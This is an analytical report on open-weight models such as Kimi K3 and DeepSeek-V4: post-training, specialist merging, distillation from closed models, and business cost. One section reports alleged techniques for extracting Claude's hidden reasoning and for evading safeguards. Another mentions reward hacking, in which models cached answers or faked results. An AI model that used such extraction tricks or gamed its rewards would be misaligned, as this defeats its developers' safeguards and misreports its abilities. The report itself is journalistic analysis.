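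Scoring is difficult because RL reinforces anything that raises the score, including cheating. When K3 wrote low-level code for chips, Moonshot's scoring penalised tricks such as storing results for inputs the program had already seen. Web projects that only faked the required result scored zero. For tasks with no automatic check, DeepSeek has the model grade its own attempts against written criteria and uses RL to improve that grading at the same time. This needs few human ratings, but a model may miss the same faults when grading as when writing.

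Moonshot also varies the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. Its training system can run K3 in several harnesses, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which exposes the model to different ways of working. Moonshot used RL to train an earlier model, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), to divide a task among several agents working in parallel, because a single agent takes longer with every added step.

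Smaller developers use similar methods. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean MoE model with 250 billion total and 15 billion active parameters. The model scored 86.8 on a Korean test of office work, compared with 3.4 for its predecessor. It roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is more than six times its size. Its developers also changed the pre-training, so the improvement can't be credited to RL alone.

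### How DeepSeek merges specialists

Training one model on many kinds of task at once can make it worse at some of them. For V4, DeepSeek instead trained more than ten specialists, in areas such as mathematics, programming, agentic tasks and following instructions. Each specialist is a complete model, unlike the experts inside an MoE layer. All started from the same pre-trained model and were trained first on worked examples in their area, then with GRPO. DeepSeek also varied the penalty for long answers to train versions that reason for different lengths of time.

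A single student model then learned from all the specialists through on-policy distillation. "On-policy" means that the student learns from text it has generated itself. In ordinary distillation, the student imitates text written by its teacher, so it gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes. DeepSeek's method minimises

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ D(π_θ ‖ π_Eᵢ)

Here π_θ is the student's probabilities for the next token, π_Eᵢ is specialist i's, and wᵢ is that specialist's importance. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. For one position in the text, it is the sum over all possible tokens v of π_θ(v) × ln(π_θ(v)/π_Eᵢ(v)). In effect, the student learns to choose what the relevant specialist would in the same situation.

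Suppose the student gives two possible tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51. Training moves the student towards the specialist's probabilities, where the divergence would be zero.

The full calculation covers more than 100,000 possible tokens at every position. A method that needs less computation compares the probabilities only for the token the student generated, but DeepSeek found that this gave noisy results and often made training unstable. Storing all the probabilities from every specialist would take too much space, so DeepSeek stores the last internal vector that each specialist computes and calculates the probabilities from it during the student's training.

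Moonshot used a form of the cheaper method for K3 and limited how strongly any one token could affect training. It merged nine specialist models, one for each combination of three areas (general, agentic and programming) and three levels of reasoning effort. K3's results suggest that the method can also work in a very large model.

On-policy distillation gives the student guidance at every token, so it learns more from each attempt than it would from RL. But DeepSeek first has to train the specialist models with RL to give them their skills. Merging mainly combines those skills in one model.

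### What K3.1 Pro gained from post-training

Comparing K3 with K3.1 Pro is close to a controlled experiment, because both have the same numbers of total and active parameters. According to IT之家, Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further with large-scale RL on hundreds of areas of work at once. It also replaced some of the full-attention layers with sparse attention.

kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a Belarusian news report, gives Intelligence Index scores of 44 for K3 and 55 for K3.1 Pro. K3's score of 57 in July came from an older version of the index.

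Nearly all of the 11 points probably come from post-training. Moonshot changed the attention layers so that the model reads less of a long text, which takes less compute but is unlikely to make its answers much better. The change may have helped indirectly by letting Moonshot run more or longer RL attempts on the same chips. Separating the two effects exactly would require a version of K3.1 Pro with the same post-training but K3's attention layers.

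The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training mattered most. The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro; plans full model weights release* lists both the additional compute and improvements to Moonshot's RL software. K3.1 Pro also generates 14 per cent more tokens than K3 on the index's tests, so part of the gain may come from longer reasoning. If Anthropic's accusations are correct, Moonshot may also have used Claude's outputs.

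The gain varies a lot between tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a computer terminal, the score rose from 13 to 65.7 per cent, but on Moonshot's internal test of long programming tasks it rose only from 56.0 to 61.2 per cent. Moonshot may have trained on environments that resemble some tests more than others. Users' experience suggests a real but more modest improvement. In Agent Arena, which ranks models by signs of success and failure in people's own sessions, K3 was 0.9 per cent above the average model and K3.1 Pro was 5.1 per cent above it.

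Some of the improvement also carried over to cybersecurity, even though Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of both stages of training for the open-weight version. On an internal test of recently discovered software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, K3.1 Pro with the security data solved 90.5 per cent, and the open-weight version solved 81.0 per cent. About five-sixths of the gain remained without the data. This is only one test, and ordinary programming is good preparation for it, but the result suggests that the model learned more from RL than how to do the particular tasks it practised.

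Post-training may still depend on a strong starting model. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports Moonshot's argument that open developers had put too little effort into pre-training, and would fall further behind closed developers if they did more post-training on models of about a trillion parameters. K3.1 Pro's gain is consistent with this argument because it built on the largest pre-training run Moonshot had described. However, the gain doesn't show how much the same post-training would have improved a smaller model.

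### How distillation from a closed model differs

To distil from a closed model, a developer sends it prompts through its public service, saves the replies and trains on them. This gives the developer far less information than DeepSeek gets from its own specialist models. At each position, the developer usually sees one token instead of probabilities for 100,000 possible tokens, and it may see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Without the full probabilities, the developer can't use the closed model to guide the text its own model writes in the way DeepSeek uses its specialists, but it can use the closed model to grade finished answers.

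Learning from a closed model can help because that model may have skills that none of the developer's own models has. For example, a developer might need about 100 attempts at a hard task to get one good training example from its own model, but only about two from a closed model. The closed model's developer has already paid for the RL that raised the model's success rate.

Distillation is common and often uncontroversial. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a legitimate method that leading labs use to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic objects when competitors secretly distill its models in breach of its terms.

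### What Anthropic, OpenAI and US officials allege

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, after the release of R1, but did not explain the claim in detail, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. That month, Google reported similar attempts to extract data from Gemini, according to Just Security.

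Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February, when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On 8 September, the FBI and two other US agencies named six Chinese companies and said the practice dated back to 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven companies and gave much larger figures.

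| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| Z.ai | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
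| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data sellers.

Much of the alleged activity was meant to obtain Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says Alibaba added a fixed instruction to its requests to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Claude's service normally replaces the full reasoning with a code that lets it retrieve the reasoning later in the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly saved these codes and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions. Z.ai allegedly also used Claude to clean up reasoning it had collected and to grade training data, and Alibaba allegedly used it to help build RL environments. These last uses are closer to research assistance than to copying Claude's answers.

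The totals may overstate how much training data the companies obtained. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. If the allegation is true, tests run through the two companies' services could have measured Claude by mistake. This problem would not affect CAISI's results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came from the downloaded weights.

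Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) also notes that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions to slow China's AI progress. Outsiders can't check the internet addresses, account data and information from unnamed partners that it used to identify the companies. But its description of the methods is detailed, and OpenAI, Google and three US agencies have reported similar activity. Chinese companies have therefore probably made heavy covert use of American models, although the effect on their own models is much less certain.

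A more specific accusation has weaker support. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of using the best outputs of Claude Fable to improve K3. Fable 5 was only five weeks old when K3 launched and had been unavailable for part of that time, so Moonshot could have used its outputs late in post-training but not for most of K3's development. In September, Anthropic said Moonshot's traffic went mainly to its Opus models, and the only attempt on Fable it described was by Z.ai. Kratsios may have had other evidence.

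Anthropic's September report includes no replies from the companies. Moonshot comes closest to answering in the K3 report, where it says it built all nine specialists in-house. That would not rule out distillation, because such a specialist can still learn from worked examples written by Claude.

### Whether uneven results point to distillation

Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected. It gives no figure for the improvement, so readers can't use the finding to estimate how many months of catching up distillation provides. Some commentators instead look for indirect evidence in the models' strengths and weaknesses.

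The Decoder argues that distillation from Claude could explain why K3 does well on general and programming tests but much worse on hacking tests. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained mainly on Claude's outputs would see few examples of advanced hacking and could match Claude in programming while still being poor at hacking. The British and American institutes that tested K3 had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so they measured skills that distillation could hardly have transferred.

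K3.1 Pro is evidence against this argument. Moonshot reports that the version without cybersecurity data scored 74.7 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. K3 had scored 32.2 per cent in the institutes' test. The setups may differ, but such a large rise suggests that K3's weakness came at least partly from too little post-training. Moonshot could also have neglected hacking because its customers pay for other things.

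Anthropic's own research also weakens the argument. It found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology and hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. If so, poor hacking results are not a reliable sign of distillation, and K3.1 Pro's good results do not rule out distillation.

Mathematics doesn't fit the pattern well either. K3 trails closed models by a wide margin on research-level questions. But in DeepSeek's comparison of six models on competition mathematics, the three open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (89.8), Kimi K2.6 (86.0) and GLM-5.1 (83.8), all beat Claude Opus 4.6 (75.3). They can't have gained that lead just by copying Opus. They could have learned from GPT-5.4, which scored 91.4, but RL also works well in mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically.

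On Apex, a harder mathematics test, GPT-5.4 scored 54.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 38.3 and GLM-5.1 only 11.5. This gap could come from imitation that copied the style of good reasoning but not its depth, or equally from less RL, a weaker pre-trained model or preparation for the more popular tests. A model never trained on another model's outputs could have the same uneven results, so they are weak evidence of distillation, and the account records are much stronger evidence.

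### If closed developers hid more or restricted access

Closed developers have begun to hide their models' reasoning and check users' identities. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic can require suspicious users to prove who they are. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for making Claude reveal its reasoning.

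So far, determined distillers have often found ways around safeguards. One company tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, and then scaled up the few that worked. When Fable's safeguards blocked Z.ai's attempt to copy its hacking skills, Z.ai switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. One developer's safeguards therefore do little unless its competitors protect their models equally well. Distillers can also get around any ban by buying recorded exchanges.

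Distillers can still copy a lot from a model when its developer hides the reasoning. A customer's computer has to receive an agent's commands to run them, so a distiller can record what the model did at each step. It can then use RL to teach its own model to reach the same results. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, yet DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview 130 days after OpenAI released it.

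Hospodářské noviny's *Čínské překvapení* cites K3.1 Pro as proof that Chinese models can keep improving despite sharp limits on access to the best American ones. This evidence is weak because Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, on records of its 23 million exchanges, which Anthropic dates to May, June and July.

Tighter restrictions would probably slow open developers but not stop them. They would have to find more solutions through their own RL, which takes more compute, and pay people or use open-weight models to write and grade examples. The leading open developers would lose most, because no open-weight model is far enough ahead of theirs to be a good teacher. Smaller developers could distil from K3.1 Pro, whose published weights let them see its full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every token.

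Closed developers could go further and not release their best models. Open developers would then start copying those models later, but the public frontier would also advance more slowly. Open models might stay about as far behind the best public models while falling further behind the unreleased ones.

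## Commercial work: performance and full cost

The best open-weight model already matches the best closed models at producing single office documents and working in a computer terminal. It is clearly behind them on long office projects, and in one test of finance work it succeeds less than half as often as they do. Kimi K3's tokens cost 30 per cent as much as Claude Fable 5's, but the saving shrinks once a buyer counts the extra tokens it uses, its failed attempts and the time people spend checking its results.

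### What the main tests ask

GDPval, a dataset from OpenAI, contains tasks from 44 occupations in nine industries. In one task, the model reads a description of five musicians' microphones, speakers and instruments and has to produce a touring band's stage plan as a one-page PDF with icons, labels and numbered lists of connections. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the company gives each model a command line and a web browser for these tasks, and a judge compares two models' files without knowing which model made which. In the first version of GDPval-AA, the judge was another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

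The company converts the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model rated d points above another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons, which is 51 per cent for a 10-point lead and 64 per cent for a 100-point lead.

AA-Briefcase is closer to a long office project. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes 91 private tasks in four projects. Each project covers several weeks of work and comes with a large archive of files. The model has to find requirements that are missing from the instructions, use the right evidence and deliver a spreadsheet, presentation or memo. The score combines a checklist with comparisons of thoroughness and presentation. The model starts each task without its own earlier work, so the test measures the handling of a large project more than weeks of continuous effort.

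AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests routine work across business software. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 private tasks in 40 simulated applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. *AutomationBench* explains that a program checks only whether the correct data ended up in the right systems. Artificial Analysis reports the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking a business rule. In its *AutomationBench-AA*, Gemini 4 Carbon completes 94 per cent of objectives, but deductions for rule violations lower its score to 77.8 per cent.

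APEX-Agents has 480 tasks, split equally among investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* describes 33 simulated workplaces with more than 160 files each on average. Mercor, which built the test, now runs 240 tasks three times each and reports how often a single attempt succeeds, according to its *Benchmarking methodology*.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as software, machine learning, security and media. A model carries out each task by typing commands and has up to eight hours to finish. Automatic checks determine whether it succeeded.

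### What developers and independent testers report

When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, it also published a table of results, which IT之家 reproduces. The last two columns below come from the organisations that run the tests and include closed models missing from Moonshot's table.

| Test | K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | Claude Opus 5.5, from Moonshot | K3.1 Pro, independent | Best closed model, independent |
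|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | 1846 | 1866 | 1856 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1866 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 73.3% | 69.5% | | Gemini 4 Neon, 79.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 69.4% | 73.5% | | Gemini 4 Argon, 82.4% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 1678 | 1803 | 1672 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1811 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 67.2% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 65.2% |

On GDPval-AA, K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 are effectively tied, since their ratings differ by 10 points and each has a margin of error of about 26. K3.1 Pro is also level with Claude Fable 5.2, the newest Anthropic model on the list, which scores 1830. This is a large change from the summer, when Mozilla put Fable 5 ahead of Kimi K3 by 92 points on the previous version of the benchmark. With that lead, a judge would have preferred Fable 5's work 63 per cent of the time.

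On AA-Briefcase, by contrast, Sonnet 5.5 leads K3.1 Pro by 139 points, which on an ordinary Elo scale would mean winning 69 per cent of comparisons. K3.1 Pro ranks twelfth, although the list includes some models several times at different levels of reasoning effort. Every model above it came out in September 2026 or later, so the time lag is short despite the large gap in scores.

The newest closed models also change the result on AutomationBench. In Moonshot's table, the open-weight K3.1 Pro beats both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra and appears to lead the field. But the table includes no Google model, and Gemini 4 Neon scores six points higher than K3.1 Pro.

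Scores on APEX-Agents need more caution. *APEX-Agents* (2026) reported a best score of 24.0 per cent in January, and Mercor's *APEX newsletter* now gives 82.4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon. Mercor published the original tasks together with model answers, so some of that improvement may come from developers training on them. Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* uses a different setup, and its leader, Alibaba's Qwen4 Max, scores only 59.1 per cent, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

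Moonshot's figures agree well with the independent ones in this table, partly because it seems to have copied many closed models' scores from the official rankings. They agree less well on HANDBOOK.md, which tests whether an agent can follow a 100-page company handbook. Moonshot reports 44.6 per cent for K3.1 Pro, 41.5 for Opus 5.5 and 38.8 for Fable 5.1. *Benchmarks*, by Surge AI, which created the test, reports 52.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 47.1 for Fable 5.1. The difference may come from the harness or the version of the test, but it is large enough to put the open-weight K3.1 Pro behind both models instead of ahead of them.

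### Scoring faults in Terminal-Bench 4.0

K3.1 Pro scored highest on Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra. This is the strongest independent result for an open-weight model in commercial work, so the test's reliability matters.

The test has needed frequent repairs. Terminal-Bench 4.0 corrected 19 tasks with unclear instructions or unreliable checks and removed eight others, including two whose solutions were public. Artificial Analysis already lists a version 4.1, which has the same 66 tasks but updated checking programs. Under Terminal-Bench's numbering system, this kind of update means that old attempts need regrading, for example because a check was too strict or a model could pass it by cheating.

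*Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the earlier version 2.0 by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of 19 agents. If the faults in version 4.0 have similar effects, they could easily reverse the order of models that are a point or two apart, but they are unlikely to hide a large gap.

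One task is worth 1.5 points, so K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 differ by less than half a task in Moonshot's table. The Terminal-Bench team says most of the remaining errors are refusals and answers that exceed the length limit. If closed models have stricter safeguards, refusals could lower their scores more, and a customer with a legitimate security task would face the same refusals. The results support a tie at the top rather than a lead for K3.1 Pro.

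Results on the other programming tests in Moonshot's table vary widely. K3.1 Pro scores 75.5 per cent on DeepSWE, which tests repairs and additions to existing software, compared with 74.2 for Opus 5.5. On ProgramBench, it scores 31.5 compared with 65.0. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* explains that ProgramBench gives the model a finished program without its source code and asks it to write a new one that behaves the same way. Working inside existing code is more common in paid programming, but the ProgramBench gap shows that good results on one kind of software work don't carry over to every other kind.

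### Where open models fall far behind

Surge AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, publishes several tests of professional judgement. The requests in these tests are less precise than those in most benchmarks, and the model often has to work out what the client needs.

| Surge AI test | Best closed model | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | Claude Opus 5.5, 42.5% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 17%; DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 12.5% |
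| Senior software engineering | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 50.6% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 16.7% |
| Healthcare | Claude Opus 5.5, 48.3% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 6%; Kimi K3, 4% |
| Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 1.2%; Kimi K3, 0% |

The healthcare and tax results don't include K3.1 Pro, so they probably understate what open-weight models can do now. In finance, K3.1 Pro scored three times as high as K3.

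Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, which turns small differences in reliability into large differences in completed tasks. An attempt at the tax test counts only if it meets 95 per cent of the grading criteria. If a task has 20 independent checks and a model must pass them all, a model that passes each check 98 per cent of the time completes 67 per cent of tasks, while one that passes each check 95 per cent of the time completes 36 per cent. Artificial Analysis (2026) found the same effect in a test of business software with all-or-nothing grading, where models passed most individual checks but completed only about half of the tasks.

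A pairwise comparison such as GDPval-AA hides this effect because it only measures which of two files is better, so two models can tie even if neither file is good enough to send to a client. Strict tests are therefore a better guide to whether a customer could use the work without corrections. The gap may also exist because developers prepare more thoroughly for well-known tests such as GDPval-AA, as they seem to do for public benchmarks in general.

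Not all closed models are ahead of the open-weight K3.1 Pro. In the engineering test, it scores slightly higher than Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, which both score 16.1 per cent, while Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead of almost everyone. In finance, Gemini 4 Argon scores 30.5 per cent and Muse Wonder 38.8 per cent, both well above K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro's finance score is close to the 18.3 per cent of Fable 5, which came out almost five months before K3.1 Pro's weights.

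For everyday writing and advice, the differences are small. In a Surge AI test where doctors, lawyers and engineers check answers to ordinary questions, Kimi K3 is 22 Elo points behind the leader, Fable 5, and their margins of error overlap. In a writing test judged by professional writers, K3 is 41 points behind, so readers would prefer its text about 44 per cent of the time. K3 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests, but neither ranking includes the newest Claude Opus and Sonnet models.

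Open-weight models therefore already match closed ones on single documents with clear instructions, many programming tasks and terminal work, and nearly match them on everyday writing. They are a few points behind in routine business automation. They cannot yet fully replace closed models for searching a large archive, identifying what the client has left out, or producing financial, medical or tax work that needs no corrections.

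### What people use and pay for

Agent Arena evaluates models on real work, using signals such as confirmations that a task is finished, praise, complaints, corrections and failed commands. It uses a randomised method to estimate each model's effect compared with the average. IT之家 reports that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions.

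K3.1 Pro runs commands far more reliably than K3 did, rising from 4.5 per cent below average to 7.9 per cent above. But it ranks only fourth among open-weight models in confirmed successes, which are probably the measure closest to what a customer pays for. The overall ranking fits the stricter benchmarks better than the ties on GDPval-AA and Terminal-Bench.

Open models' share of use has grown quickly on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models. The figures come from Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*:

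| Week beginning | Total tokens | Closed models from four leading US developers | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The closed models' share fell by almost two-thirds, but their use grew nearly fortyfold in 18 months. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models with the most tokens in August were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese.

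Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed developers earned 96 per cent of model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. This fits the prices Taboga gives for the same months. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, against $0.23 for open ones, so they accounted for 97 per cent of spending.

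At those prices, the four US developers' 23 per cent share of tokens in July 2026 would have earned them about 70 per cent of the revenue. Their actual share of revenue could be quite different, because both groups' prices have changed. But the calculation shows that open models can handle most of the tokens and still earn a minority of the revenue.

OpenRouter's figures probably overstate how popular open-weight models are. Its customers are developers who can change models easily, and the figures exclude requests that companies send directly to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. They also exclude open-weight models that organisations run on their own machines, which partly offsets the overstatement.

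Taboga reports that Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 with a leading US model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek. Such cases show that some buyers find open models good enough, although companies that tried to switch and gave up are less likely to make the news.

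### Why buyers still pay for closed models

Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and the model is only one part of it. A programming assistant also needs a harness, connections to the customer's files and software, enough chips to answer quickly, and someone to call when it fails. Publishing a model's weights provides none of these. Within days of launching Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing capacity.

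Contracts matter most to banks, hospitals, law firms and governments. They need to know how a supplier handles their data, and they want a company that is legally responsible if something goes wrong. Chinese law can also require Chinese suppliers to cooperate with state intelligence. A customer can avoid sending data to China by running the weights on domestic machines or through a domestic provider, but then has to check the model for other risks and find someone else to accept legal responsibility.

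A company that switches from Claude to another model also has to adapt its tools, permissions and tests, and instructions that worked well before may work badly with the new model. Lindy's example suggests that large enough savings outweigh this work. Taboga cites an estimate that moving suitable work to open models would save customers around $25 billion a year, so many buyers either value the other parts of the service highly or have not yet found switching worth the trouble.

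Mozilla surveyed about 1,400 developers and found that 79 per cent used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones and half used both. The share of projects that reached production was 12 percentage points lower with open models. When asked about their main difficulties with open models, 27 per cent named computing costs, 26 per cent security, privacy or compliance, and 23 per cent the complexity of running them. Only 17 per cent said the models were not good enough.

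Mozilla concludes that the obstacle for open models is tools rather than ability. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the survey supports the conclusion for many ordinary projects. The survey provides less evidence about difficult work, where weaker performance would lead to failed tasks and more checking.

### From price per token to cost per finished task

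A low price per token saves less if the model uses more tokens. Artificial Analysis spent $2,437 running its full set of tests on Kimi K3 and $5,631 on Claude Fable 5, according to Taboga. K3's price per token was 30 per cent of Fable 5's, but its total cost was 43 per cent. K3 wrote about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median for other models. At $15 per million, those tokens account for about $1,950 of the $2,437.

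The cost of one attempt is

c = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

If each attempt costs c dollars to run, a person spends r dollars' worth of time checking it, and a share p of attempts succeeds, the cost per finished task is (c + r)/p. This spreads the cost of the failures over the successes. It leaves out harm from mistakes the checker misses.

Suppose that on the same task, Fable 5 reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000, while K3 reads 300,000 and writes 40,000. At $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, Fable 5 costs $2 + $1 = $3. At $3 and $15 per million, K3 costs $0.90 + $0.60 = $1.50. The table combines these costs with two pairs of success rates. In the first pair, the models are nearly equal, as on Terminal-Bench. In the second, the gap is the one between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 in Surge AI's finance test. Checking, where it applies, takes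 ten minutes at $60 an hour, or $10.

| Success rates (open, closed) | Checking cost per attempt | Open model, cost per finished task | Closed model, cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65%, 66% | none | $2.31 | $4.55 |
| 65%, 66% | $10 | $17.69 | $19.70 |
| 17%, 42.5% | none | $8.82 | $7.06 |
| 17%, 42.5% | $10 | $67.65 | $30.59 |

With equal success rates and automatic checks, the open model costs about half as much. When a person has to check the work, the saving falls to 10 per cent, because the checker's time costs far more than the tokens. On the harder tasks, the open model costs more even without a human checker, and more than twice as much with one.

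More generally, the open model is cheaper if its success rate divided by the closed model's is greater than (c₁ + r)/(c₂ + r), where c₁ and c₂ are the open and closed models' costs per attempt and r is the cost of checking each attempt. In this example, the open model needs more than half of the closed model's success rate if checking is free, but more than 88 per cent of it if checking costs $10. Open-weight models therefore have the greatest advantage in large volumes of simple work that software can check, such as sorting messages, extracting data or making small code changes that have good tests.

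Time can matter as well. Taboga gives speeds of 32.9 tokens per second for K3 and 73.4 for Fable 5. In the example, K3 would take 20 minutes to write its 40,000 tokens, and Fable 5 would take less than five minutes to write its 20,000. The difference may not matter for an overnight job, but it would for a programmer waiting for the result.

### Why MoE saves computation but not memory

Kimi K3 uses 3.7 per cent of its parameters on each token, but all 1.56 terabytes of its weights have to be in memory because the router may choose any expert for the next token. A dense model with 104 billion parameters would do about the same arithmetic per token and need only 55 gigabytes for its weights, stored at 4 bits per parameter plus scaling factors. It would be weaker but would fit on one large chip.

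Tom's Hardware notes that vLLM, a common program for running models, needs at least eight Nvidia GB300 chips to run K3, and several machines for production use. Each of the eight chips would hold about 195 gigabytes of the model's weights and would also need memory for users' text.

An MoE model also runs efficiently only if many people use it at once. Chips process different users' tokens together so that they can load each expert from memory once and apply it to several tokens. If the load is even, the probability that an expert in K3 receives no tokens from a batch of B is (1 − 16/896)ᴮ. With 100 tokens in a batch, 83 per cent of a layer's experts are used, but the average across all its experts is fewer than two tokens each. The chips therefore have to read most of the model from memory to produce very little text. With 10,000 tokens, each expert processes about 179 on average, so the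 chips process far more tokens each time they read its weights.

This gives large providers an advantage over a company that runs its own copy. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3. At an assumed $4 an hour each, renting them costs $256 an hour, or about $2.2 million a year. At Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, and ignoring the charge for input, the same money would buy 17 million output tokens an hour, enough to supply 144 users continuously at K3's normal speed. A company that needs fewer tokens would pay less by buying access, though it might still run its own copy to protect its data.

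Smaller models avoid this problem but perform much worse. On version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model that runs on one server scored 52.6, and the best that runs on one GPU scored 40. Mozilla puts these about 10 and 23 points below the best closed model, when the best open-weight model of any size was three points behind. An organisation that must keep its AI on one server is therefore much further from the frontier than comparisons based on Kimi K3 suggest. Inkling-Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, fits on a single chip, but that chip needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory.

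### How prices fall

The price of a fixed level of performance falls quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) calculates what it cost to run benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. It keeps only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, then estimates how the price of a given score changed over time.

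| Test | Yearly fall in price | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 |

The software result, which is closest to commercial work, is too uncertain to show that prices fell at all. For open-weight models alone, prices fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. Gundlach and colleagues treat open-weight prices as a better measure of technical progress, because many companies can offer the same model and competition keeps their profits low. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, they attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. MoE models were usually the cheapest open-weight models at moderate and high accuracy, but they also tended to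 be newer, so the design can't explain all of the price difference.

Over a longer period, Mozilla finds that the price per token of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. That is about threefold a year, slower than Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate. The two measures cover different dates, and Mozilla's, unlike theirs, doesn't count how many tokens a model needs.

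The best models, by contrast, have become more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running whichever model held the record rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, as models became larger and reasoned for longer. Open-weight models have also become more expensive as they approached the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens in January 2025, and Kimi K3 cost $15 in July 2026. The next month, DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla describes as the first increase in an open model's list price.

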